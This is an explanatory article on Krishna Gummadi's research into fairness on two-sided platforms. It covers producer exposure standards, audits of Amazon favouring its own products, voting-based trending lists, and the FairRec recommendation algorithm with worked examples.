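# Krishna Gummadi's research on fairness in two-sided platforms, recommendation and ranking

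## Deciding what fairness to producers and customers means

Krishna Gummadi is a computer scientist who studies large online systems and how they treat the people who depend on them. He is a scientific director of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, where he heads the Networked Systems research group, and a professor at Saarland University, according to MPI-SWS's *Krishna Gummadi's Short Bio*. The institute's 2026 news page, *AI, Computing and Society*, still lists him in both roles. He joined the institute's faculty in July 2005 and became a director on 1 June 2019, according to Saarland Informatics Campus's *Krishna Gummadi appointed MPI-SWS Director*.

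Part of Gummadi's research concerns two-sided platforms, which are online services, such as Airbnb, Amazon or Spotify, that connect producers with customers. A producer is anyone who supplies what the platform recommends or ranks, such as a seller, host, musician or driver. Gummadi did all of this work with co-authors. Abhijnan Chakraborty, formerly at Gummadi's institute and later at the Indian Institutes of Technology in Delhi and Kharagpur, co-wrote most of the papers. Gourab Patro, Arpita Biswas and Niloy Ganguly worked on recommendation, Asia Biega on ranking, and Abhisek Dash, Saptarshi Ghosh and Animesh Mukherjee on audits of Amazon.

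Much of this research drew on "Foundations for Fair Social Computing", a project for which Gummadi won an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council in 2017. The grant was worth 2.49 million euros over five years, according to Saarland Informatics Campus's *Krishna Gummadi awarded ERC Advanced Grant*. Gummadi's proposal, summarised on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, set out ten principles of fairness under three headings from the study of organisations: fairness of outcomes, fairness of the process, and openness about both. The project's last report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, defines a fair computation as "one that is perceived as just by the participants". This is hard to achieve in a marketplace, because the seller at the bottom of a list of results can find it unjust even when the shopper thinks it is fair.

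### What a platform shares out

A recommender system starts from relevance scores, the platform's estimates of how much each customer would value each item. The platform computes these scores from data such as ratings, clicks, play counts and distance. It then usually shows each customer the k items with the highest scores, which is called top-k recommendation.

In a simple example, a food-delivery app has two customers, Ana and Ben, and four restaurants, but its screen has room for only two restaurants. Ana and Ben have the same tastes. For both, restaurant A scores 9, B 7, C 5 and D 3, so top-2 recommendation shows A and B to both customers.

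Patro, Biswas and colleagues (2020), in *FairRec*, measure what each side gets out of such a list. Customer utility is the summed relevance of what a customer sees, divided by the highest sum she could have had:

utility of u = (sum of V(u, p) over the items shown) ÷ (sum of V(u, p) over her k best items)

where V(u, p) is the relevance of item p to customer u. Ana and Ben both have 16/16, or 1. A producer's exposure is the number of customers to whom the platform shows it: 2 each for A and B, nothing for C and D. With m customers and k places on the screen, exposures always add up to m × k, here 4. Exposure is therefore a fixed stock, and whatever one restaurant gains another loses.

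Customers look mostly at the top of the screen, a tendency known as position bias, but counting this way assumes that they look equally at everything on it. In *Alexa, in you, I trust!*, Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) model position bias by assuming that attention shrinks by a constant factor with each rank. They set the chance of a click at 0.35, because about 35% of Amazon shoppers click the first result. Second place then gets 65% as much attention as first place, and third place 42%.

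Top-k recommendation suits Ana and Ben perfectly but gives C and D no views. Patro and colleagues simulated the same policy on public data, with 20 recommendations per customer. Among 855 New York businesses on Google Local, the less exposed half received 5% of all exposure when the scores came from a standard statistical model of customers' tastes. When the score was a business's rating divided by its distance from the customer, the less exposed half received 32%, presumably because customers in different streets have different nearest restaurants. On the music service Last.fm, the less exposed half of the artists received 11%. The results are simulated, not records of what either service displayed, but they show that a policy can produce this much inequality without being designed to. Producers who get no views may leave, and then customers have less to choose from.

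Suppose the app instead favors the restaurants by always showing the two with the least exposure so far. Ana opens it first, when all four restaurants have zero exposure, so the app breaks the tie by relevance and shows her A and B. Ben arrives next and gets C and D. Every restaurant now has an exposure of 1, but Ben's utility is 8/16, or 0.5, while Ana's is still 1. If the app had shown A and D to Ana and B and C to Ben, exposure would have been just as equal, and the same total loss would have been split evenly, leaving each customer with a utility of 0.75. When Patro and colleagues simulated the least-exposed-first policy, they found that customers lost utility overall and that some lost far more than others.

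Robin Burke of DePaul University had stated the general problem a few years earlier in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (2017), which sorted recommender systems by whom they should treat fairly. A bank that recommends its own credit cards need only consider fairness to customers. If the microlending site Kiva recommended loans, it would have to consider fairness to borrowers, since its lenders are in effect donors. A rental site may need to be fair to both minority tenants and minority landlords. Burke also pointed out that producers are passive, because they have to wait for a suitable customer to arrive and rely on the platform to recognise the opportunity. Variety within each list does not ensure fairness to producers, because a platform can show everybody the same varied list and leave most producers out. Burke's examples mostly concern protected groups, whereas Patro and colleagues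 ask for fairness to each individual producer and customer.

### Five standards

Fairness rules differ in how much exposure they give each producer. In a simple example, three producers, X, Y and Z, share 100 slots, and in each slot one customer sees one producer. The producers' relevance scores are 50, 30 and 20 for every customer. The table shows how different rules would divide the slots and what share of the maximum possible utility the average customer would keep.

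| Rule | X | Y | Z | Average customer utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Equal exposure | about 33 | about 33 | about 33 | 0.67 |
| Exposure in proportion to relevance | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.76 |
| Minimum of 15 each, the rest to the best | 70 | 15 | 15 | 0.85 |

Equal exposure is the easiest rule to explain to a producer, and it does not require anyone to trust the scores. But it reduces these customers' utility by a third. Patro and colleagues also reject it because producers guaranteed equal exposure have less reason to improve.

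Proportional exposure treats relevance as a measure of what a producer deserves. Its attraction is that it avoids the sharp cutoff of top-k recommendation, under which a producer only slightly less relevant than the best may get no exposure. Biega, Gummadi and Gerhard Weikum adopted this standard for rankings in *Equity of Attention* (2018), and Singh and Joachims proposed a similar one in the same year. The standard depends on the relevance scores, however, and Biswas, Patro and colleagues object in *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (2022) that these are only estimates, contain noise and may already favour popular producers. If so, sharing exposure in proportion to the scores reproduces the inequality it was meant to correct. Z's 20 might reflect only a lack of reviews, and with only 20 slots Z will be slow to collect more.

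A guaranteed minimum follows the logic of the minimum wage, which has narrowed the gap between incomes without making them equal. Every producer gets some exposure, and the platform can still send most customers to what they like best. In the example, the floor can be anywhere from 0, which is the winner-takes-all rule, to 33, which is equal exposure with one slot left over. Patro and colleagues let the platform choose. Raising the floor from 15 to 25 lowers average utility in the example to 0.75, slightly below what proportional sharing achieves. The rule also ignores the difference between Y and Z, which both get 15 slots at the lower floor although Y's score is 50% higher. Real customers differ in their tastes, so a floor lowers utility less than it does in this example, because the platform can show Z to the people who like Z. The FairRec algorithm makes use of these differences.

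Patro, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *Incremental Fairness in Two-Sided Market Platforms*, judge fairness to producers by how much an update changes the exposure they already have. Research in behavioural economics suggests that people judge a new system by how far it moves them from their present position, and a business needs time to adjust to a jump or a collapse in demand. On this view, an update is fair to producers if the absolute changes in their shares of exposure add up to less than some small number. Moving three producers from shares of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 in one step would give a total of 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.40, so the platform should spread the change over several steps. The weakness of this standard is that it limits the speed of a change without regard to its direction, so any distribution passes, however lopsided, as long as the platform leaves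 it alone.

Another standard, an equal say for every user, applies when a platform shows everybody the same list, such as a list of trending topics. The platform cannot match that list to each person's taste, so it has to decide whose preferences determine what goes on it. If it counts clicks or posts, the most active users have the most influence. *Equality of Voice* (2018) instead treats the choice as an election. This has the appeal of any one-person-one-vote rule, but it guarantees nothing to producers.

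The choice among these standards depends partly on how far the designer trusts the relevance scores. Proportional exposure depends on accurate scores, whereas a minimum limits the damage when they are wrong. All five standards also presuppose a neutral platform that divides exposure among others. In *A Survey on Multisided Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Shafiloo, Stratigi and Stefanidis count the platform as a stakeholder with its own revenue to protect, and treat balancing all these interests as an open problem.

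### Audits of Amazon

Amazon is the clearest example of a platform with a stake in which products sell, because it sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers. Gummadi and his co-authors have audited it repeatedly by collecting what its pages display.

In *When the Umpire is also a Player*, Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) studied Amazon's private-label products, such as AmazonBasics batteries. They collected the recommendations on the pages of 10,775 backpacks and 5,352 batteries on Amazon's Indian site. They compared the "organic" recommendations, which come from what other customers viewed, with the sponsored ones, which are advertisements. On average, an Amazon battery appeared among the organic recommendations on 46 other products' pages and among the sponsored ones on 520, compared with 11 and 9 for other companies' batteries.

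Dash and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for product ratings, popularity and seller quality, since better products might earn more recommendations. They estimated that private-label backpacks got about 17% fewer organic recommendations than comparable backpacks, and about twice as many sponsored ones. They answer the objection that advertisements always favour the advertiser by arguing that Amazon runs the auction for the advertising space, may know its rivals' bids, and can reserve space for itself. The comparison assumes that organic recommendations are an unbiased baseline. If they are not, it understates how much Amazon favours its own products.

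Exposure matters more on a voice assistant, which typically offers one product and gives every other producer no exposure. In the Alexa audit, Dash and colleagues put 1,000 shopping queries to an Amazon Echo in India and ran the same searches on the desktop site at the same time. In 68% of cases, the desktop search ranked at least one product above the one that Alexa put in the cart. The team then asked 100 people, mostly men and mostly in their twenties, to choose between the results for 30 queries on which the two disagreed. The respondents preferred the top desktop result 73% of the time. Alexa's explanations were also unreliable. It described its pick as "a top result" for 251 queries, but 66 of those products were not on the first page of the desktop results.

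Two later audits covered Amazon's sites in India, the United States, Germany and France. Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Nudges toward Related Sellers on E-commerce Marketplaces*, studied the Buy Box, the panel with the purchase buttons. When several sellers offer the same product, an algorithm picks the default seller for this panel. They collected more than 75,000 instances of sellers competing for the Buy Box, and also showed 200 people the competing offers for 60 products. The respondents chose Amazon, or merchants in which it holds a stake, in 31% of cases, while the algorithm chose them in nearly 80%. The gap is very large, although the respondents were not making real purchases and Amazon may know things about a seller's reliability that they did not.

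Respondents preferred Amazon itself partly because its figures left out some delivery complaints. When Amazon handles a seller's delivery, it can remove complaints about delivery from that seller's record. Sellers who use another carrier can't get such complaints removed, even when the carrier is just as much to blame. Once respondents saw figures that included the deleted complaints, first-choice votes for Amazon and its associated merchants fell by almost half.

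The other audit, *Sponsored is the New Organic* (Dash, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), ran 4,800 searches. In about 85% of them, at least one advertisement came before the first organic result. In 48% to 70% of cases, depending on the country and the search setting, the leading advertised products cost on average at least one and a half times as much as the leading organic results. According to the abstract, the advertised products were also mostly of poorer quality, but the customer ratings in the paper support this only for Germany and France, not for the United States or India. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024), a series of studies of how Amazon favours itself, deliberately leaves open whether any such practice breaks competition law.

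The most recent work studies software that shops on the customer's behalf. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), a paper from Gummadi's institute and Microsoft, Khan, Amani and colleagues reused the Buy Box data and had language models pick the seller. Like the surveyed customers, the models gave more weight to price and ratings than Amazon's algorithm did. They also followed instructions. When told to care about price, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48%. The study used models from 2024 and 2025, most of them small.

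Few of those sellers are widely known, and the models behaved differently when given well-known names. When Khan and colleagues had them choose among news articles on 3,855 events, swapping the outlets' labels changed which articles the larger models picked. Telling them not to favour any source made little difference.

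## Choosing one list for everyone by holding an election

*Equality of Voice* treats choosing a list shown to everyone as an election, and applies the idea to Twitter's trending topics and a newspaper's most-read stories. Gummadi, Chakraborty, Patro, Ganguly and Patrick Loiseau presented the paper in 2019 at FAT*, a conference on fairness in computing. The hashtags or stories are the candidates, people vote by tweeting or reading, and the K items on the list are the winners. The site holds a new election every few minutes or every day.

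Viewed as elections, these lists had very low turnout. The team collected a 1% sample of US tweets from February to July 2017, written by about 15 million users. In the average election cycle that July, 0.052% of those users (about 7,800) took part by using a hashtag. Each cycle had at least 3,000 candidate hashtags, and most of those that trended had support from less than 0.001% of users (fewer than 150). Only 35% of participants voted just once. The others used several hashtags or repeated the same one, though the team did not know whether Twitter counted the repeats.

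These turnout figures are too low. A 1% sample misses most of the people who tweet in any 15-minute period, but it catches a much larger share of those who tweet at some point in six months. The true turnout could be up to a hundred times higher, which would still be only about 5%.

Gummadi had already studied who these few people were. *Who Makes Trends?* (Chakraborty, Messias and colleagues, 2017), which he co-wrote, examined 1,430 hashtags that trended in the United States between July and September 2016. The team ran face-recognition software on profile photographs to estimate the gender, race and age of each hashtag's promoters, the people who tweeted it before it trended. The promoters differed significantly from Twitter's US users in gender mix for 61% of the trends, in racial mix for 80%, and in the combined mix of gender, race and age for 88%. Middle-aged black women were underrepresented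 more often than any other group. The software made many mistakes. On 100 of the photographs, its estimates matched volunteers' labels 88% of the time for gender, 79% for race and 68% for age group.

A mismatch between the demographics of one hashtag's promoters and those of Twitter's users is not necessarily unfair. Black users were 53% of the promoters of #GrowingUpInABlackChurch and 14% of Twitter's US users, as one would expect given the topic. It matters more that the same groups were underrepresented among the promoters of many trends.

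Hyperactive users are still a problem. Munich lets residents propose projects for part of the city's budget, and its website can sort the proposals by number of comments. Hausladen (2026), in *Fair Feed Ranking for Participatory Budgeting*, found that one account wrote about 40% of all comments in the 2026 round, mostly on its own proposals and those of one other account.

### Three requirements

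*Equality of Voice* sets three requirements for a fair list. The first, which gives the paper its title, is that every user gets an equal say, no matter how often they tweet or whether they tweet at all.

Proportional representation protects groups with shared tastes. Suppose n users are choosing K items, and a group of them all rank the same set of items above everything else, though not necessarily in the same order. If the group has at least q × n/(K + 1) members, then at least q items from its set should be on the list. On a ten-item list, a group of one eleventh of the users, about 9%, is entitled to one item.

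Anti-plurality requires the list to exclude any item that a majority of users rank near the bottom. The designer sets the cutoff for "near the bottom."

The team chose the single transferable vote (STV), a voting rule from social choice theory, the study of how groups make joint decisions. The same field later supplied the standards behind FairRec. Proposals for STV date back to 1819, and Ireland, Malta and Australia use it to elect national legislators, according to *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Lederer and colleagues, 2024). Each voter ranks the candidates. With n voters and K seats, the quota needed to win is n/(K + 1), rounded down, plus one. A winner's surplus votes pass to those voters' next choices. If nobody reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out and all of that candidate's votes pass on in the same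 way.

Because the quota depends on K, an item can lose its place when the list gets longer. That would be awkward for a site with a "show more" button. Aziz and colleagues designed another proportional rule that avoids this problem.

### Counting 100 votes

*Equality of Voice* illustrates STV with 100 voters and five items. Items 1 and 2 belong to one category, items 3 and 4 to another, and item 5 represents an extreme opinion.

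| Item | Category | Voters who rank it first | Voters who rank it last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C1 | 30 | 3 |
| 2 | C1 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | C2 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | C2 | 19 | 6 |
| 5 | Extreme | 22 | 78 |

Plurality voting picks the items with the most first choices. If the list has two places, it elects items 1 and 5. Item 5 wins a place even though 78 of the 100 voters rank it last, because the 39 supporters of the second category split their votes between items 3 and 4.

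Under STV, an item needs a quota of 34 votes to win (100/3, rounded down, plus one). No item has that many first choices, so item 2 drops out and its 9 votes go to item 1, which wins with 39. Item 1's 5 surplus votes go to item 4, which now has 24. Item 3 now has the fewest votes, so it drops out and its 20 votes go to item 4, which wins with 44. The two winners, items 1 and 4, come from different categories.

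The team had to assume where some of these votes would go, since the table does not link each voter's first choice to her second. But item 5 loses under any assumption, because the 78 voters who rank it last prefer all four of the others, and 78 votes are enough for two quotas of 34.

With four places, the quota falls to 100/5 plus one, or 21, so items 1 and 5 win at once with 30 and 22 first choices. If item 1's 9 surplus votes go to item 2 and item 5's single surplus vote goes to item 4, item 2 still has the fewest votes, 18, and drops out. Items 3 and 4 take the remaining places. The list now includes the item that 78 people rank last and leaves out item 2, which only 8 people rank last.

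*Equality of Voice* says that STV satisfies anti-plurality, except for items that a large enough minority prefers. This is a big exception because proportional representation can require an item that anti-plurality forbids. Item 5 is such an item in the four-place election, so no voting rule could satisfy both requirements there. On a list of ten, proportional representation requires including a hashtag that a tenth of users rank first, even if everyone else ranks it last.

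Which requirement to give up depends partly on whether people can ignore what they dislike. Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026), in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, contrast a buffet, where guests can skip dishes, with a shared playlist, where everyone has to hear every song. For cases like the playlist, they propose giving each group veto power in proportion to its size. One way to do this is to reverse every ballot, use STV to elect the items to leave out, and keep the rest. In the four-place election only one item has to be left out, and item 5 is elected for removal immediately, with 78 votes against a quota of 51.

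A trending list is somewhere in between, since a reader can skip a hateful hashtag but the site still spreads it. But the proportional veto would be dangerous there. With 1,000 candidates and ten places, any group of more than one in 991 voters could keep a hashtag off the list by ranking it last, so an organised 0.1% of users could suppress a topic they didn't want anyone to discuss. Hausladen proposes a milder remedy for budget proposals, in which a resident may reject one proposal only after supporting two others, and each rejection lowers the proposal's position. It has so far been tested only on simulated voters.

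### Ballots for people who did not vote

STV works best when everyone submits a full ranking, but people can't realistically rank 1,000 hashtags every 15 minutes. The team therefore inferred the ballots, including those of people who had been silent.

For news, they used data from the Norwegian newspaper site Adressa, where only 4.54% of readers read anything on a given day. They divided the time each reader spent on each story by the average for that story, then converted the results into ratings, with the top fifth of a reader's values becoming a 5 and the bottom fifth a 1. They predicted ratings for unread stories by matrix factorisation. This standard technique describes each reader and each story by a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying each number in the reader's list by the matching number in the story's list and adding the products comes close to the known rating.

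That did not work for Twitter, where hashtags change constantly and most tweets got no likes or retweets. The team looked instead at whom people followed. Twitter users group accounts into named lists, and Gummadi and others had earlier used those names to identify experts on thousands of topics. Someone who follows several experts on a topic is probably interested in that topic, and a hashtag that several of those experts use is probably about it. The team ranked hashtags for each user by how well their topics matched the user's interests, then moved any hashtags the user had tweeted to the top. They did this for 300,000 users, a random 2% of the 15 million.

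They then ran an election for every 15 minutes of July 2017 and compared the winners with those of other methods. They counted a user as satisfied if at least one of her ten highest-ranked hashtags won, and as disliking any hashtag in the bottom tenth of her ranking.

| Method | Whose votes count | Users satisfied | Users who dislike the average winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote counted | Active users | Under 50% | About 25% |
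| Plurality | Active users, one vote each | Under 50% | About 5% |
| Twitter's own trends | Not public | Under 50% | About 5% |
| Plurality on inferred ballots | All sampled users | Over 70% | Almost none |
| STV on inferred ballots | All sampled users | Over 70% | Almost none |

The results for Adressa were similar. STV also chose the hashtags whose users came closest to Twitter's US population in gender, race and age, although it used no demographic data. Under almost all the other methods, women were heavily underrepresented among the users of more than 40% of the winning hashtags, and men among the users of only about 15%. Under STV the two figures were nearly equal. The team believes this is because hashtags whose users came disproportionately from one group ranked low on most people's ballots.

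The demographic result is the most convincing of these, because the estimates of gender, race and age came from photographs and were independent of the ballots. Satisfaction is a weaker test because the team scored the winners on the same inferred preferences that had chosen them, which favored both methods based on those preferences over Twitter's own list. "Dislike" is also a strong word for what they measured. The inference detects which topics a person follows, not which side she takes, so she may just be uninterested in a hashtag at the bottom of her ballot.

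STV itself seems to add little. Plurality does about as well when it also counts everybody's inferred ballots, so much of the gain in the table probably comes from including silent users. Plurality also shares part of STV's guarantee to minorities, as *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2015) proves that it always elects any candidate whom at least n/K voters rank first. STV should do better when a group splits its votes among similar items, as in the 100-voter example, but the averages show no sign that this happened often.

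A follow-up on the Adressa data suggests the same thing. In *Two-Sided Fairness in Non-Personalised Recommendations*, Mondal, Bal and colleagues (2020) ran six voting rules on inferred scores for 63,260 readers and 865 articles. They measured how many of the ten winners were among each reader's own ten favourites. The average was 89.4% for STV and 87.8% for plurality. Both figures are suspiciously high, because they imply that the typical reader had almost the same ten favourites as everyone else, out of 865 articles. Either Adressa's readers were very alike, or the factorisation used to infer the scores had removed most of their differences. If it had, the minorities that proportional representation should protect were already missing from the scores when the voting rules were applied.

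### Objections to inferred ballots

There is only limited direct evidence that the ballots are accurate. For Adressa, the typical error was 0.87 on the five-point scale, compared with about 1.41 for guessing 3 every time. But the team could only compare predictions with ratings for stories that people had chosen to open.

For Twitter, ten volunteers ranked ten hashtags in each of 15 election cycles. The team compared their rankings with the inferred ones using Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.702, and the team reports 0.317 for a random order. But a random order should average zero, and 0.317 is very unlikely to arise by chance with this many rankings. Either the coefficient or the baseline was not the standard one, so it is hard to tell how good 0.702 is. The volunteers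 were also active Twitter users, whereas the method matters most for people who are silent.

Predictions that are mostly right for individuals can still misstate a group's overall support for a proposal. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, where a model predicts 75% of the missing votes correctly but lowers a popular proposal's estimated approval from 80% to 40%, because most of its mistakes are in the same direction. They tested a range of models on four public consultations with about 90,000 participants and a million votes, and found that models with similar accuracy differed substantially in how well they preserved the pattern of support. This is a serious problem for *Equality of Voice*, which checked the accuracy of individual rankings and ratings but not of the totals.

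Some evidence is more encouraging for STV. *Generative AI voting* (2024) used language models to estimate how people would vote, and found that errors in the estimates changed the winners less under voting methods designed for fairness than under simple majority voting. The estimates were also more useful for people likely to abstain than for voters in general. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) draws on the same findings to argue that such methods can protect elections against AI errors. However, the language models were least consistent on complex ballots with many options, and 1,000 hashtags is a large number of options.

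Inference also opens a new route for manipulation. *Equality of Voice* recommends STV partly because working out how to vote dishonestly under it is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. But NP-completeness describes only the worst case. Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, simulated millions of single-winner elections with up to 128 candidates. In almost every one, a computer could easily find a way for one voter to change the result or prove that no such way existed. When there were many voters, one voter usually could not change the result.

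The team also argues that to force one topic onto a list of ten, an attacker would need a quota of fake accounts, which is about 1.4 million if there are 15 million voters. But that figure applies only if the attacker has to cast the votes. A hashtag's inferred topics depend on which experts tweet it, so a handful of well-chosen accounts might move it up the ballots of everyone who follows those topics, and the difficulty of manipulating STV would not prevent this.

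In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, a paper from Meta, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) reduce the information needed from each person by using approvals instead of full rankings. Whenever at least n/K users approve of the same comment, the list must include something that at least one of them approves of. Their algorithm adds comments until it has covered every such group, then fills the remaining places with the comments that score highest on the platform's own measure. They tried it on discussions of campus protests, with eight comments on each list. When the measure was engagement, the share of users with nothing they approved of fell from 18% to 5%, while the list's total engagement score fell by only about 5%. But most of the approvals were again inferred, and the team warns that the results come from re-ranking old data and need a live test.

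The alternative is to ask people, and Springham, Elkind and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multiwinner Voting with Spatial Preferences under Incomplete Information* that a few questions per voter can be enough for a strong form of proportional representation. Each question is about how far the voter would go on a single issue. In a large electorate, the number of questions depends on the number of issues and, more weakly, on the length of the list, but not on the number of candidates. The proof assumes that each voter has a range of acceptable positions on every issue, which seems more plausible for budget proposals than for hashtags.

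## Recommending to each customer with a minimum exposure for producers

A platform that gives each customer a separate list doesn't have to decide whose preferences count, but it can still leave most producers out. In the three simulations by Patro and colleagues, top-20 lists gave the less exposed half of producers between 5% and 32% of all exposure. Their algorithm, FairRec, guarantees producers a minimum number of appearances in these lists and tries to spread the resulting loss of relevance evenly among customers. The five researchers presented it at the Web Conference in 2020 and extended it in 2022 (Biswas et al.).

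FairRec borrows from the theory of fair division, which studies how to divide goods among people who value them differently. Here the goods are products and the people are customers. Unlike an ordinary good, a product can go to any number of customers, but no customer may get the same product twice, and each customer must get exactly k products.

For producers, the standard is the maximin share (MMS), the largest number of showings that the platform could guarantee to all of them at once. With m customers, k slots each and n producers, it is mk/n, rounded down. The platform chooses a setting, alpha, between 0 and 1, and guarantees each producer

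ℓ = α × mk/n showings, rounded down.

For customers, the standard is envy-freeness up to one item (EF1). Complete envy-freeness is often impossible, since two people who both want a single item can't both have it. EF1 requires only that no customer would prefer another's list to her own once one item is removed from the other's list. If A(u) is the list of customer u and V(u, p) is the relevance of product p to her, then for every other customer w:

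sum of V(u, p) over A(u) ≥ (sum of V(u, p) over A(w)) − (the largest V(u, p) in A(w))

Both sides of the inequality use u's own scores. The economist Eric Budish defined EF1 and MMS in 2011, in work on allocating university courses.

### The two phases

FairRec puts the customers in an arbitrary order and makes ℓ copies of every product. In the first phase, the customers take turns, and on each turn the customer gets the product she values most among those that still have copies left and are not already on her list. The phase ends when the copies run out, or when the turn passes to a customer who already has every product that remains. The second phase has no limit on copies and fills each customer's empty slots with the products she values most among those not yet on her list.

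Suppose four customers with two slots each value four products as follows.

| Customer | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Top-2 recommendation shows a and b to everyone. The MMS is 4 × 2/4 = 2, so with alpha at 1, FairRec makes two copies of each product. In the first round, customers 1 and 2 take both copies of a, and customers 3 and 4 take b. In the next round, customers 1 and 2 take c, and customers 3 and 4 take d. The eight copies fill all eight slots, so the second phase adds no recommendations.

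When alpha is 0.5, each product has one copy. Customers 1 to 4 take a, b, c and d in turn. The second phase then gives b to customer 1 and a to everyone else. The table shows each customer's list and utility.

| Customer | Top-2 | FairRec, alpha 0.5 | FairRec, alpha 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b: 1.00 | a, b: 1.00 | a, c: 0.71 |
| 2 | a, b: 1.00 | a, b: 1.00 | a, c: 0.81 |
| 3 | a, b: 1.00 | a, c: 0.93 | b, d: 0.50 |
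| 4 | a, b: 1.00 | a, d: 0.92 | b, d: 0.85 |
| Showings of a, b, c, d | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

Halving the guarantee cuts the average loss of utility from 28% to 4%. The lists at full MMS satisfy EF1, but customer 3 loses half her utility while customer 4 loses 15%. Customer 3 values customer 1's list at 1.3 and her own at 0.7. EF1 permits this because it allows one item to be ignored, and without item a, customer 1's list is worth only 0.5 to her. Since each list has two items, that means ignoring half the list. EF1 also doesn't compare customers' losses.

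Much of customer 3's loss comes from bad luck in the order of turns. If customers 2 and 3 swapped c and d, the lowest utility would rise from 0.50 to 0.69 and the average from 0.72 to 0.76, and every product would still be shown twice.

FairRecPlus, which Biswas and colleagues added in 2022, can remove some of this bad luck. After each round, it computes who envies whom. If the envy forms a loop, the customers in it pass their lists around so that each gets one they prefer. In the next round, customers whom nobody envies choose before those they envy. In the example, customers 3 and 4 envy customers 1 and 2 after the first round because 3 and 4 did not get a. If the order of the next round is 3, 4, 1, 2, customer 3 gets c and customer 2 gets d, which is the swap described above.

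In the worst case, the number of steps FairRecPlus takes grows with the fourth power of the number of customers, whereas FairRec's grows only in proportion to it. On Google Local, with alpha at 0.5, FairRecPlus reduced envy but raised average utility only from 0.9834 to 0.9841. For most platforms, the improvement is probably not worth the extra computation.

### What the proofs guarantee

Some producers can miss the guarantee because the first phase may stop early. It stops when it reaches a customer whose list already includes every product with copies left. Products not on her list have used up their copies, so only the products on her list, at most k, can fall short. Patro and colleagues conclude that at least n − k producers receive their full MMS and that every producer gets at least one showing. On Google Local, with 855 businesses and 20 slots, at least 835 businesses receive their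 full MMS.

Biswas and colleagues prove that at least a 1 − ℓ/(m + 1) share of producers get their guaranteed exposure. At full MMS on Google Local this bound is almost the same as before, and at alpha 0.5 it rises to 98.8%. The producers who miss out are likely to be the least wanted, since customers take their copies last. The second phase follows customers' preferences, and in the experiments it reduced the shortfall only a little.

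Both papers also claim to prove that FairRec always satisfies EF1. They argue that a customer who chooses earlier in each round has no reason to envy one who chooses later. The later customer likes her first pick at least as much as the earlier customer's second, her second at least as much as the earlier customer's third, and so on. So only the earlier customer's first pick can cause envy, and EF1 permits envy that removing one item would eliminate.

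This proof has a gap because it assumes that each customer could have taken whatever the other took, but FairRec never gives a customer the same product twice. Suppose three customers have four slots each and there are six products, so each product has two copies at full MMS.

| Customer | p | q | r | s | t | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
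| 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

In the first two rounds, customer 1 takes p and q while the others use up r and s. Customer 1 then has to take t and u, but customer 2 can still take p and q. Customer 1 values her own list at 20 and customer 2's at 34, or 24 without its best item, so EF1 fails even though customer 1 chose first in every round. FairRecPlus produces the same lists.

Such failures may be rare in practice. In the experiments, average envy under FairRec was very low, close to that of top-k recommendation, which is zero because every customer gets their favourites. But a platform that wants to promise EF1 would still have to check the finished lists.

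EF1 also applies only to customers. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) considers dating and job sites, where the platform recommends people on each side to the other, and requires that nobody on either side envy another's opportunities to be recommended. A policy that achieves this always exists, but it may produce fewer successful matches.

### Results on Google Local and Last.fm

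The Google Local data covered 11,172 customers, and the Last.fm data covered 1,892 listeners and 17,632 artists. The team compared FairRec with top-k, random and least-exposed-first recommendation, and with mixtures that filled half of each list by relevance. The 2022 paper added two published methods to the comparison, one that gives less exposed products a bonus on their scores and one that maximises customer utility subject to a minimum exposure.

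In the Google Local test that scored businesses by rating and distance, with 20 slots and alpha at 0.5, average customer utility was 0.983, with a standard deviation of 0.017. About 99% of businesses received the guaranteed minimum exposure. The average business lost 3.8% of the exposure it had under top-20 lists, counting businesses that gained exposure as having lost nothing.

This was the most favorable of the three tests, because top-20 lists were already less unequal in it than in the other two. The utilities also come from the same predicted scores that FairRec used to build the lists, and no customer saw the lists. The statistical model of tastes learned from only 25,686 reviews, about 2.3 per customer, so its scores must be rough.

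FairRec kept customer utility higher than the two published methods did. The published method with a minimum exposure reduced inequality among producers almost as much as FairRec, but the team stopped it after 100 iterations to limit computing time, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well that method would do if fully optimized.

Biswas and colleagues also tried giving better-rated businesses a larger guarantee. A business rated 5 got the full MMS, and one rated 3.2 got 60% of it. FairRec met every guarantee, and average customer utility stayed very close to 1. This addresses the complaint that a flat minimum gives producers no credit for quality, but it again requires trusting the ratings.

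### How far the "minimum wage" comparison holds

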